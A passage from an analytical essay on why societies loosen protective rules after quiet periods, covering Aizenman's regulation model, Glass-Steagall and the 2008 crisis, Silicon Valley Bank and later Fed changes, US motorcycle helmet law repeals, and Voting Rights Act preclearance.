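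Their starting belief depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like a memory of *a* crises and *b* quiet periods. After *t* quiet periods, people estimate the chance of a crisis in the next period, if there were no regulation, as:

*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *t*)

With *a* = *b* = 1, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in two quiet periods. With *a* = *b* = 10, people start from the same 0.5 but with ten times as much experience, so the same fall takes twenty periods. A lucky run of quiet periods therefore does the most damage when financial products are new. Aizenman suggested this happened with some of the exotic derivatives that American firms sold before 2008.

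The amount of regulation people want also depends on who would be hurt. In Aizenman's example, a crisis costs each victim a quarter of their income. If a crisis comes, 30 percent of people are certain to be victims, and each of the other 70 percent has an even chance. Spending a share ρ of income on regulation multiplies the probability of a crisis by:

*Q* = 2e^(−50ρ) / (1 + e^(−50ρ))

This equals 1 when spending is zero and falls toward 0 as spending rises, with each extra dollar reducing it by less. Voters want more regulation until another dollar would save them less than a dollar of expected loss. The 70 percent majority considers only its own 50 percent chance of being hurt. It chooses ρ = 0.026, or 2.6 percent of income, which cuts the chance of a crisis from 50 percent to about 21 percent. A planner who counted everyone's losses would spend more, because the average person has a 65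 percent chance of being hurt.

Aizenman gives the planner's choice as 0.0415. Once the estimated risk has fallen to 0.25, he finds that the majority spends nothing, while the optimum is still 0.02. But the two figures for the optimum don't follow from his stated assumptions. They come out only if 70 percent of people are certain victims, in which case those people would be the majority and would vote for more regulation than the planner wants. With 30 percent certain victims, the results are:

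| Estimated risk without regulation | Quiet periods to get there if *a* = *b* = 1 | If *a* = *b* = 10 | Majority's choice of ρ | Optimal ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| 33% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Aizenman's conclusion still holds after the correction, but over a narrower range. The majority stops paying for regulation when its estimate of the risk falls below about 34 percent, and the planner would stop at about 26 percent. Voters abolish rules that the planner would keep only when the estimate is between those two figures. This disagreement exists even before the first quiet period, because it comes from who would be hurt in a crisis. Quiet periods also lower the planner's estimate, and if that estimate is accurate, loosening the rules is a sensible response to the lower risk.

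The estimate is inaccurate because Aizenman derives the formula for *P* for an economy with no regulation, but regulation is in force in his example and cuts the risk by more than half. Anyone who uses the formula there makes the same mistake as the reviewer who forgets that the rule is in place. With *a* = *b* = 1, people who allowed for the regulation would lower their estimate to 45 percent after one quiet period, not 33 percent. The majority would then abolish regulation after four quiet periods instead of one. These voters would still abolish it eventually, because each cut in regulation makes the next quiet period stronger evidence that the danger is small.

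### Effort the public can't see

A supervisor who talks a bank out of a reckless investment usually does it in private. The public knows roughly what regulation costs but has only a vague idea of how hard the regulator is working, and Aizenman argues (Claim 5) that this difference makes the problem worse.

Suppose that a regulator's effort is either *h* above average or *h* below it. The public sees only a signal equal to the effort plus random noise, which is equally likely to be +*h* or −*h*. When effort is high, the signal is 2*h* half the time, and the public knows that effort was high. Otherwise the signal is zero. Low effort with noise of +*h* would produce the same signal, so the public assumes average effort. On average, the public credits the regulator with only half of the extra effort. If no crisis follows, people attribute too much of the calm to a safe economy and become less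 willing to pay for regulation later.

By the same arithmetic, the public gives a lazy regulator too much credit half the time and then overestimates the danger. So hidden effort doesn't always weaken support for regulation, and the effect is strongest after a regulator has done the job well.

### Over-regulation after a crisis

Aizenman also warned that a crisis can lead to too much regulation, but his formula for updating beliefs doesn't produce this by itself. If *a* = *b* = 1 and a crisis comes after two quiet periods, the estimated risk rises from 25 percent to 40 percent, still below the initial 50 percent. Over-regulation requires a further surprise, such as a crisis that costs far more than anyone expected. This can happen when investors feel unable to judge the odds and markets for risky assets disappear. Voters may then accept rules that prevent crises but also block much useful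 lending.

Useful rules are hard to defend and excessive ones are hard to detect, because nobody can identify the people whom a prevented crisis would have ruined or the entrepreneurs who would have started companies if a bank had been free to lend to them. Aizenman did not model over-regulation formally. He also acknowledged that Mexico and South Korea had responded to the crises of the 1990s by opening their financial systems further.

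The United States probably over-regulated some banks after the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the law is named after, and Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its bank regulation at the time, both later said this threshold was too low.

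To avoid both errors, Aizenman proposed two measures that would improve the evidence. Large financial institutions would regularly file confidential reports on their risks, and one agency would do the work of several, so that the public could see its effort more easily. He also wanted regulators to be independent of politicians, as many central banks are, and wanted countries to agree on minimum standards, so that a government would have to break an agreement to loosen its rules in good times. These changes would take the decision partly away from voters, which helps only if the experts judge the danger better. An independent regulator could also mistake a long period without a crisis for evidence that the danger is low. If a rule were no longer needed, an international agreement could still prevent a country from dropping it.

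### What the model leaves out

Aizenman's model leaves out lobbying. People vote according to their own expected losses, and banks have no more influence than anyone else. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Underregulation and Overregulation*, a 2011 version for a World Bank conference volume, argues that lobbying would make under-regulation in good times worse, because the people who gain from loose rules have more money to spend. Aizenman expected a similar effect if people pay too little attention to rare disasters before they happen and too much just afterward.

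In *Comment on “Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Underregulation and Overregulation”*, the economist Jong-Wha Lee (2011) doubted that voting was the main problem. He put more weight on regulators' inability to keep up with financial innovation and with risks that spread across the whole system. He also asked who could act as the planner who knows the right amount of regulation.

Another gap in the model is that it treats the underlying chance of a crisis as fixed, so calm affects only what people believe. Lee's comment noted that the risk models banks use encourage them to take more risk when markets are calm. If so, quiet years can increase the danger, because bankers who worry less can make riskier loans, while the public's estimate of the danger falls. Measles, by contrast, doesn't become more infectious when parents stop worrying about it.

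Aizenman suggested testing whether longer periods of calm lead to faster deregulation. He noted that deregulation may itself prolong the good times before a crisis, so a correlation would not show which caused the other. Two American repeals provide a less formal test.

### The end of Glass-Steagall and the 2008 crisis

Thousands of banks failed in the Depression, and many in Congress blamed banks that had speculated in securities, such as stocks and bonds, or sold bad ones to their own customers. In 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which sell and trade securities. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began loosening the separation in 1987. In November 1999 the Senate voted 90 to 8 for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which allowed one company to own both kinds of bank.

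Supporters mostly cited a changed economy or a general faith in markets. President Bill Clinton said that Glass-Steagall was "no longer appropriate to the economy." Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers welcomed "a system for the 21st century," and Senator Phil Gramm said that "we have learned that government is not the answer." In a 1997 speech that Aizenman quotes, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan had already predicted that "market-stabilizing private regulatory forces" would gradually replace many government structures.

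Senator Bob Kerrey came closest to illustrating the preparedness paradox when he called fears of another meltdown like 1929 "dramatically overblown." Senator Byron Dorgan, who voted against the bill, predicted that people would say in ten years that Congress had passed it because "we forgot the lessons of the past."

But more than 1,600 American banks failed or needed federal help between 1980 and 1994, in the years before Glass-Steagall was repealed. Many got into trouble because of bad loans to property developers, farmers and oil companies, a kind of lending that Glass-Steagall had never restricted. Supporters of repeal could reasonably argue that separating commercial banking from the securities business guarded against the wrong danger, and they had evidence from before the rule existed. The economic historian Eugene White found in 1986 that about 26 percent of national banks failed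 between 1930 and 1933, but only about 7 percent of those with large securities businesses. The comparison makes the securities business look safer than it was, because the banks in it were larger and small rural banks failed most often. It is still evidence against the idea that selling securities was what ruined banks in the Depression.

The Banking Act of 1933 also created federal deposit insurance, which gave depositors much less reason to withdraw their money in a panic. Insurance probably did more to keep banks safe in the following decades than the separation of commercial and investment banking did. When a law contains several rules, a long period without a crisis can't show which of them prevented one.

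Critics blamed the repeal of parts of the Glass-Steagall Act for the 2008 crisis. Their best example is Citigroup, formed in a 1998 merger that would have had to be partly undone without the 1999 repeal law. Its investment-banking arm lost heavily on mortgage securities, and the government provided $45 billion in capital and guaranteed about $300 billion of its assets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that repeal also did harm indirectly, by bringing the risk-taking culture of investment banks into commercial banking.

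Defenders of repealing Glass-Steagall reply that most of the firms at the center of the crisis did not depend on the repeal. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large commercial bank, the kind of firm the law was meant to produce. Washington Mutual failed because of losses on home loans, which the law had allowed, and AIG was an insurer. Repeal may even have helped during the crisis, because JPMorgan Chase could buy Bear Stearns and Bank of America could buy Merrill Lynch.

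The defenders of repealing Glass-Steagall have the better case on whether repeal caused the 2008 crisis. Without repeal, Citigroup might have been smaller and easier to rescue, but American lenders would still have made the bad mortgages, and investment banks would still have packaged and sold them. The order of events is weak evidence that repeal caused the crisis, or that Glass-Steagall was responsible for the calm before it.

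Aizenman attributes the 2008 crisis more to dangers that regulators had never covered. They had little information about the risks of investment banks, hedge funds and AIG. By June 2008, AIG had sold guarantees on $307 billion of assets belonging to American and European banks. Regulators' lack of information fits his argument about new products better than the idea that people had forgotten the 1930s.

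### The 2018 banking law and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank's stricter standards included liquid asset requirements and annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for these standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide which to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve loosened its rules in 2019. No US bank failed in 2018, compared with 157 in 2010.

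President Donald Trump said at the signing that Dodd-Frank's rules were "crushing community banks," but most community banks were far below the $50 billion threshold. For the banks in between, supporters argued that a failure would not endanger the wider financial system. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank in California, had told a Senate committee in 2015 that his bank "does not present systemic risks." He cited its business model and risk management, not the lack of recent failures.

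Supporters also said the threshold was out of date. Some increase was reasonable, since US output grew by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2018, but raising the $50 billion threshold at the same rate would have brought it only to about $69 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

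Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses and not doing enough about those they did identify. According to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, the review also found that the loosening after the 2018 law and a shift in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective. KQED described that shift as a move toward less assertive policing of banks.

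Under the old threshold, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the stricter standards from about 2018, but the new threshold delayed them until after the bank had grown past $100 billion. By the review's calculation, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the old liquidity requirement in December 2022. That would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on three months before the bank failed.

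However, the review concluded that the old, stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure," though they would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

There are good reasons to doubt that the earlier, stricter rules would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The liquidity rule assumed that withdrawals would be spread over 30 days, but the bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85 percent of its deposits in two days. The Federal Reserve's stress tests would probably have missed the danger, since interest rates fell in the harshest 2022 scenario. The old capital rules ignored losses on bonds that a bank said it would hold to maturity, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on such bonds. Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring.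 Neither had a holding company, so the Federal Reserve's stricter standards for holding companies would not have covered them before or after the threshold was raised.

Later reviewers disagreed about how much the loosening mattered. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Federal Reserve's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, blamed the looser rules for weak supervision only during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

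In 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned a further review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as hurried and limited in scope. Bowman (2026) announced the first results on September 18 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. EconoTimes reported the main finding under the title *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, but Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) uses the weaker wording that staff "knew, or should have known." The reviewers also found deep cultural failures in the Federal Reserve's bank oversight, according to Once (2026) in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*.

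These findings are less independent than they look. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary report assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Bowman had voted for the 2019 loosening. In a February letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published critics' fear that the new review was meant to shift blame away from deregulation. In a June letter, the committee (2026) alleged close ties between the consulting firm and Randal Quarles, who designed the loosening. Barr also had an interest, because he was in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months and could blame some of its problems on his predecessor's policy.

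The old rules would probably have revealed trouble sooner and improved the bank's chances of survival, without guaranteeing it. If supervisors knew about the weaknesses nine months ahead, a lack of information was not the main obstacle, and Aizenman's proposal for more reporting would not have been enough. The bank had also repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 it changed the assumptions in its risk model, which reduced the measured risk without changing the actual risk. The breaches were precursors, meaning steps toward failure that had not yet done serious harm, and they were recorded in years when no bank failed.

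### How US bank rules changed in 2025 and 2026

If calm made officials forget the danger, they should have been reluctant to loosen bank rules soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed. In July 2023, regulators proposed tighter capital requirements. The planned increase was 16 percent for the affected bank holding companies, and a 2024 revision set it at 9 percent for the very largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. In March 2026, regulators rescinded the 2023 plan and proposed a replacement, which R Street Institute supports in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

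The 2023 plan was partly a reaction to the bank failures, but it also carried out an older international agreement, Basel III. Basel III is close to the global minimum standard that Aizenman wanted, and it has been a weak restraint on the United States. On December 1, 2026, more than a decade after countries settled the core standards, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to complete its version shortly.

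Other changes are already final or in effect. In November 2025, regulators lowered a requirement that the largest banks hold capital in proportion to their total size, regardless of how risky their assets are. They argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds.

The Federal Reserve also announced in October 2025 a 30 percent cut to its supervisory arm, according to The American Prospect (2026), a critic of the policy. In new principles published the same month, the Fed told supervisors to concentrate on serious financial risks. Bowman, in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, justified the principles by pointing to the flaws that Silicon Valley Bank's failure had exposed.

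On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve changed its stress tests. The board voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite public comment each year on the scenarios and models, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) said its aims were transparency, public accountability and less volatile capital requirements.

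More changes to the thresholds are likely. Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, reports that banks hope the thresholds for stricter capital rules will rise with economic growth. The Federal Reserve is developing a proposal to update fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. According to EconoTimes, Bowman argues that a fixed threshold covers more banks as prices rise and the economy grows, even if those banks have become no riskier.

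Officials did not give the absence of failures as a reason for any of these changes, and Bowman gave a failure as the reason for changing supervision. The Federal Reserve's explanations therefore aren't evidence that officials made the mistake described by the preparedness paradox. The paradox could still have played a part, because Aizenman's model is about how much regulation the public demands, and officials may find it easier to loosen rules when few voters are worried about banks. A simpler explanation is that the 2024 election changed who was in charge. Banks had also lobbied hard against the 2023 plan. Aizenman's model includes neither political parties nor lobbying.

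Some of these reasons are sound. Adjusting thresholds for growth stops a rule from becoming stricter by accident. The case for changing the stress tests is more mixed. Stress tests provide evidence of danger before a bank fails, much as setting a computer's clock forward did before 2000. Public comment could expose a bad scenario, such as one in which interest rates never rise. But banks that know more about the test may learn to pass it without becoming safer, and averaging results over two years delays the warning. If a bank's result implies a capital buffer of 3 percent one year and 5 percent the next, the average is only 4 percent.

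In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision." She is right that a long list of findings is useless if nobody acts on it. But after a 30 percent cut in supervision and an instruction to focus on fewer risks, a shorter list could mean either that banks have become safer or only that fewer people are checking them.

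## Motorcycle helmet laws repealed and restored in US states

Motorcyclist deaths, unlike banking crises, happen every year, whether or not the law requires helmets. Even in 1997, the year with the fewest deaths in two decades, 2,028 motorcyclists died in the United States. Legislators who repeal a helmet law can soon see how deaths change and compare the results with other states. Most states repealed or narrowed their helmet laws anyway, which suggests that missing evidence is not the main reason legislators repeal useful rules.

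### Federal penalties and state laws

In 1967 the federal government told states to require helmets for all motorcycle riders or lose certain highway funds. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*, counted 22 states with such laws by the end of that year. Michigan became the first state to repeal its law in 1968, according to Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013). But by July 1975, 47 states and the District of Columbia had all-rider laws, according to IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows*. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund.)

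Motorcyclists' groups argued that the laws violated their constitutional liberties and lobbied Congress, which ended the penalty in 1976. By 1980 about half the states had repealed their laws or narrowed them, often to cover only young riders. Congress later pressured the states again, and six adopted all-rider laws between 1989 and 1994. It removed the pressure in 1995, and six states had dropped their laws by 2003. The National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* lists 17 states with all-rider laws in April 2026, 30 with partial laws and three with none.

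States therefore changed their helmet laws more in response to federal funding than to deaths. This helps researchers, because a repeal that depends on a federal decision is less likely to coincide with some other change on a state's roads.

### What repeals at different dates show

As with whooping cough vaccination, helmet laws changed at different times in different states, which helps to rule out other causes. A national trend, such as older riders or more powerful motorcycles, should affect all states at about the same time, but an effect of the law should appear in each state when that state changes its law.

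Five states repealed all-rider helmet laws between 1997 and 2000. *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida* (Ulmer and Northrup, 2005), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives deaths and registrations for each state. The table uses these figures to compare the two years before each repeal with the two years after, leaving out the year of the repeal.

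| State and year of repeal | Deaths | Registered motorcycles | Deaths per motorcycle | Deaths per motorcycle, rest of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1997 | +29% | +27% | +1% | +3% |
| Texas, 1997 | +37% | +14% | +20% | +2% |
| Kentucky, 1998 | +58% | +14% | +39% | +14% |
| Louisiana, 1999 | +126% | +32% | +71% | +15% |
| Florida, 2000 | +71% | +43% | +19% | +9% |

In every state except Arkansas, deaths per motorcycle rose faster after repeal than in the rest of the country. Arkansas had only 38 deaths in the two years before repeal and 49 in the two years after, too few to show much. Kentucky's and Louisiana's numbers are also small, but it is unlikely that something unrelated raised deaths in four states just as each one repealed its law.

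Texas required helmets for all riders in 1968, narrowed the law in 1977, restored it in 1989 and repealed it in 1997. Helmet use rose from under 50 percent to 95 percent after the 1989 law and fell from about 97 percent to 66 percent after the 1997 repeal. Severe head injuries among hospitalized riders fell by 55 percent after the restoration, and traumatic brain injuries rose markedly after the repeal.

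In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed 20 studies of death rates and found that most rates were 20 to 40 percent lower under laws requiring all riders to wear helmets. In studies that covered both the start and the repeal of a law, deaths fell when it began and rose by a similar amount when it ended. *Differences in outcomes of mandatory motorcycle helmet legislation by country income level* pooled 13 studies from several countries and found 29 percent lower odds of death after helmet laws, although individual results varied widely.

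Louisiana restored its all-rider law in 2004, but its death rate did not return to its pre-repeal level, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. This doesn't show that the restored law failed, because motorcycle deaths had been rising nationally for seven years (CNNMoney, 2005) and Louisiana's rate might have been even higher without the law.

### Estimating the effect of Florida's repeal

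From July 1, 2000, Florida let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. The state had 337 motorcyclist deaths in 1998 and 1999 combined, and 575 in 2001 and 2002. The repeal can't account for all 238 extra deaths, because there were far more motorcycles on the road. The death rates per 10,000 registered motorcycles per year were:

| | 1998–99 | 2001–02 | Change |
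|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 7.87 | 9.38 | +1.51 |
| Rest of the US | 5.55 | 6.08 | +0.53 |

A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the place where the rule changed:

1.51 − 0.53 = 0.98 extra deaths per 10,000 motorcycles

Florida averaged about 306,500 registered motorcycles in 2001 and 2002, so the repeal led to about 30 more deaths a year, or about 288 instead of about 257. A state that still has a helmet law can use the same difference, about 1 death per 10,000 motorcycles, to estimate its death rate without the law. If it has 6 deaths per 10,000 motorcycles, it could expect about 7 without the law.

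The calculation assumes that Florida's rate would otherwise have risen by the same amount as the rate elsewhere. If it would instead have risen by the same percentage, the estimate falls to 23 deaths a year. Applying the percentage method to deaths alone, without dividing by registrations, gives 62, because it treats all of Florida's extra growth in motorcycling as an effect of the repeal.

The repeal may have caused some of that growth, though. Opponents of helmet laws say that riders buy more motorcycles and ride more when they can choose what to wear, and registrations did grow faster after repeal in Arkansas, Louisiana, Texas and Florida. If the repeal attracted new riders, their deaths are part of its effect even if each ride is no more dangerous. Deaths per motorcycle therefore measure the added risk to a rider, while total deaths are closer to the number of lives lost because of the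 repeal. A full account should also include the new riders' enjoyment of riding.

Ulmer and Northrup's own estimate was much higher. They modeled monthly deaths in Florida and in neighboring Georgia, which kept its law, and found 9.1 extra deaths a month in Florida, or about 109 a year, with no significant change in Georgia. Their final model dropped registrations, so this figure probably includes many deaths caused by the growth in riding. Deaths in Florida had also started rising in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect. In those six months, 107 of the 115 people killed were wearing helmets.

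Miles ridden would be a better denominator than registrations, because the risk comes from riding. But there are no reliable mileage figures for motorcycles in individual states, and such figures could change the answer. Nationally, the average motorcycle traveled 2,645 miles in 1998 and 1,909 in 2002. If mileage fell as sharply in Florida, the calculation above still holds. But if Floridians rode as far as before, their deaths per mile rose by 19 percent while the national rate rose by 49 percent, and the apparent effect of the repeal disappears.

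### Risk compensation and deaths per crash

Counting deaths per crash avoids the mileage problem. A crash that a rider survives because of a helmet is like a blocked attempt, since the dangerous event still happens and the police record it. *Florida's weakened motorcycle helmet law* found that deaths per 1,000 people involved in motorcycle crashes rose 26 percent, from 30.8 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02.

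This measure would miss any effect of helmets on the number of crashes. Opponents of helmet laws argue that helmets cause crashes by restricting sight and hearing, and that riders without helmets take more care because they feel more exposed, which is called risk compensation. If risk compensation were strong enough, the drop in crashes after repeal would offset the greater danger in each one.

The Florida data don't support the claim that helmets cause crashes. Police recorded 285 motorcycle crashes per 10,000 registered motorcycles in 1994, 211 in 1999 and 209 in 2001. Crashes had been falling steadily under the helmet law, and the decline almost stopped after the repeal. A study of Nebraska and five neighboring states without an all-rider helmet law found that Nebraska's crashes per registered motorcycle fell by 26 percent after its law took effect in 1989. If helmets caused crashes, the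 rate should have risen, although some riders may have ridden less, which would lower it.

The main study on the other side, Stolzenberg and D'Alessio's *Born to Be Wild* (2003), concluded that Florida's repeal had little observable effect on deaths or serious injuries. It also reported that the crash rate among older riders fell by about 21 percent after the repeal. But its data began in 1986, and much of that fall had probably happened before the law changed.

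Stolzenberg and D'Alessio used riders under 21 as their comparison group because the law still required them to wear helmets. Ulmer and Northrup objected that many young riders stopped wearing them anyway. Among riders under 21 who died, the share without a helmet rose from 26 to 45 percent. The objection is correct, but it doesn't explain the result for deaths, because the comparison group had almost no influence on that part of the model.

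The bigger problem is that 18 months of data after the repeal were too few. The study's estimate was a 14 percent rise in the death rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 35 percent. That isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the repeal had no effect, and it is compatible with the other estimates for Florida.

Florida's helmet law also protected fewer riders than it appeared to. In a 1998 survey, almost every rider wore something on their head, but about 35 percent wore helmets that did not meet the federal standard. A guest on a St. Louis radio program, quoted by KCUR (2021), said many Missouri riders wore flimsy plastic helmets to show contempt for the law.

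NHTSA estimates that helmets prevent 37 percent of rider deaths (*Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use, Associated Injuries, and Related Costs*). After the repeal, 47 percent of Florida riders wore proper helmets, 6 percent wore substandard ones and 47 percent wore none. Deaths per crash should have risen by about 9 percent if substandard helmets gave no protection, or by about 28 percent if they worked as well as proper ones. The observed rise was 26 percent, which is within that range.

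### Michigan after 2012

In April 2012 Michigan let riders aged 21 and over go without helmets if they met training or licensing conditions and carried $20,000 of extra insurance. *The Impact of Michigan's Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compares the years before and after. Helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 94 to 71 percent. Among patients at trauma centers, the share with head injuries rose from 43.4 to 49.6 percent, and the share who needed brain surgery or similar treatment rose from 3.7 to 6.5 percent.

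The share of riders in crashes who died was 3.3 percent before and 3.2 percent after. Opponents of helmet laws could fairly cite this, but one year of data on each side is too little to rule out an effect. In the study, 5.4 percent of riders without helmets died, compared with 2.8 percent of riders with helmets. At those rates, the fall in helmet use would have added about 21 deaths to a yearly total of around 120, and totals of that size often differ by 15 or so from one year to the next by chance. The study also had no comparison state.

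### Why most repeals lasted

Florida's rising motorcyclist deaths were public knowledge, but PropertyCasualty360 (2006) reported that many motorcyclists came out every year to oppose restoring the old law, and it expected no change soon. Missouri narrowed its law in 2020, after governors had vetoed repeals in 1999 and 2009, according to Call Newspapers. By 2024 the state's transportation department reported that motorcyclist deaths had risen 47 percent since 2020, while deaths in other vehicles were falling. KBIA (2024) quoted Don Mayhew, chairman of the responsible House committee, as saying of the deaths, "I don't disagree that the helmet laws made a difference," but his committee did not discuss restoring the law.

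Mayhew accepted that the law had saved lives, so he was not making the mistake described by the preparedness paradox. Supporters of repeal mostly argue that competent adults should be free to risk their own lives if they harm nobody else, a principle associated with the philosopher John Stuart Mill. This argument is stronger against helmet laws than against school vaccine mandates, because an unvaccinated child can infect others. Jones and Bayer's *Paternalism and its discontents* describes how concern for liberty shaped American helmet laws despite overwhelming evidence that they reduce deaths.

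Better evidence can't settle this dispute. If Florida's repeal causes 30 more deaths a year, one legislator may consider that tragic but acceptable for the sake of freedom, while another considers it plainly too many. Correcting the figure to 25 or 40 is unlikely to change either mind. *A broader liberty* defends the second view, arguing that the number of lives saved can justify protecting adults from their own choices.

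Evidence matters more if riders' injuries cost other people money. The Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Motorcycle helmet repeal linked to 26% rise in crash-related hospital costs* describes a 2026 study that compared Michigan with Wisconsin, Minnesota, Kansas and Colorado and found that repeal raised the average hospital bill by $5,785 per patient. Public insurance programs and hospitals paid some of that increase. In Florida, the required $10,000 of insurance would have fully covered fewer than a quarter of the riders hospitalized with head injuries.

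These figures refute the claim that riders bear all the costs themselves, but a state could also respond by requiring more insurance. *Harm and Helmets* rejects social costs as a justification for paternalistic safety rules. The cost argument would also justify banning motorcycles, which would save even more money.

Seat belt laws also restrict adults for their own good, but they became stricter while helmet laws weakened, so concern for liberty doesn't fully explain the repeals. Reason, a libertarian magazine, attributes the difference partly to motorcyclists' enthusiasm for fighting helmet laws. Car drivers never organized against seat belts on the same scale. Some Missouri lawmakers also argued that bikers were avoiding the state and spending their money elsewhere, according to ABC 17 News.

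Bills in Congress in 2026 would repeal the District of Columbia's helmet rule. A co-sponsor called this a first step toward rolling back helmet laws across the country (Woodard (2026), *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back*). Safety groups opposing the bills point to 68 motorcyclist deaths in the District over ten years (Austin (2026), *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC*). Those deaths happened with the rule in force, so they are evidence that motorcycling is dangerous but not that the rule works. The states that repealed their helmet laws provide much better evidence for keeping the District's rule.

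## Federal approval of US voting changes: a rule with an expiry date

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states and counties with a history of keeping Black citizens from voting to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. The requirement would expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it four times before the Supreme Court halted preclearance in 2013. By then the covered places had a much better record, and the justices disagreed about whether that was a reason to stop supervising them.

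### How preclearance worked

The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but it achieved little for most of the next century. In the Supreme Court's *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts described how Southern states adopted literacy tests and similar devices in the 1890s, and replaced them with new ones whenever a court struck them down. Lawsuits were slow, and preparing one could take 6,000 hours of combing through registration records. Shortly before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, about 6 percent of Black Mississippians of voting age were registered to vote.

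Preclearance shifted the burden of proof to covered states and counties. Before making a voting change, they had to show that it had neither the purpose nor the effect of restricting the vote because of race. They could seek approval from the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or from three federal judges in Washington. The requirement applied to everything from a statewide redistricting plan to the relocation of one polling place.

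The original formula covered any place that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. It applied to six Southern states, 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona. By 2013, the covered places were nine whole states, counties in five others and two townships in Michigan (Heritage Foundation, 2023).

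A covered place could "bail out" if, for ten years, it had used no banned test, had no proposal refused and lost no voting discrimination suit, among other conditions. Nearly 200 places did so. Courts could also add places that the formula had missed, as they did with New Mexico and Arkansas.

Two other parts of the Act matter for judging preclearance. Congress banned literacy tests throughout the country in 1970 and made the ban permanent in 1975. Section 2, also permanent and nationwide, lets voters and the government sue over discriminatory voting rules after a state or county has adopted them.

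### Four renewals and the record for the last one

Congress meant preclearance to be temporary, but the terms grew longer:

| Year | Term | Change to the coverage formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 years | Original formula, using 1964 data |
| 1970 | 5 years | Added places that met the test in 1968 |
| 1975 | 7 years | Added places that met it in 1972, and counted English-only voting materials as a test where a language minority was large enough |
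| 1982 | 25 years | None, but bailout became available to more places |
| 2006 | 25 years, to 2031 | None |

The 2006 law also committed Congress to reconsider the extension after 15 years. It therefore had both a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a review clause, which requires a reassessment but leaves the law in force if nobody acts.

Before renewing the rule in 2006, Congress held 21 hearings and compiled more than 15,000 pages of evidence, according to Ginsburg's (2013) dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder*. The House passed the renewal by 390 votes to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0. Despite forty years of improvement, few legislators voted against the rule, though some who voted for it may have thought it unnecessary.

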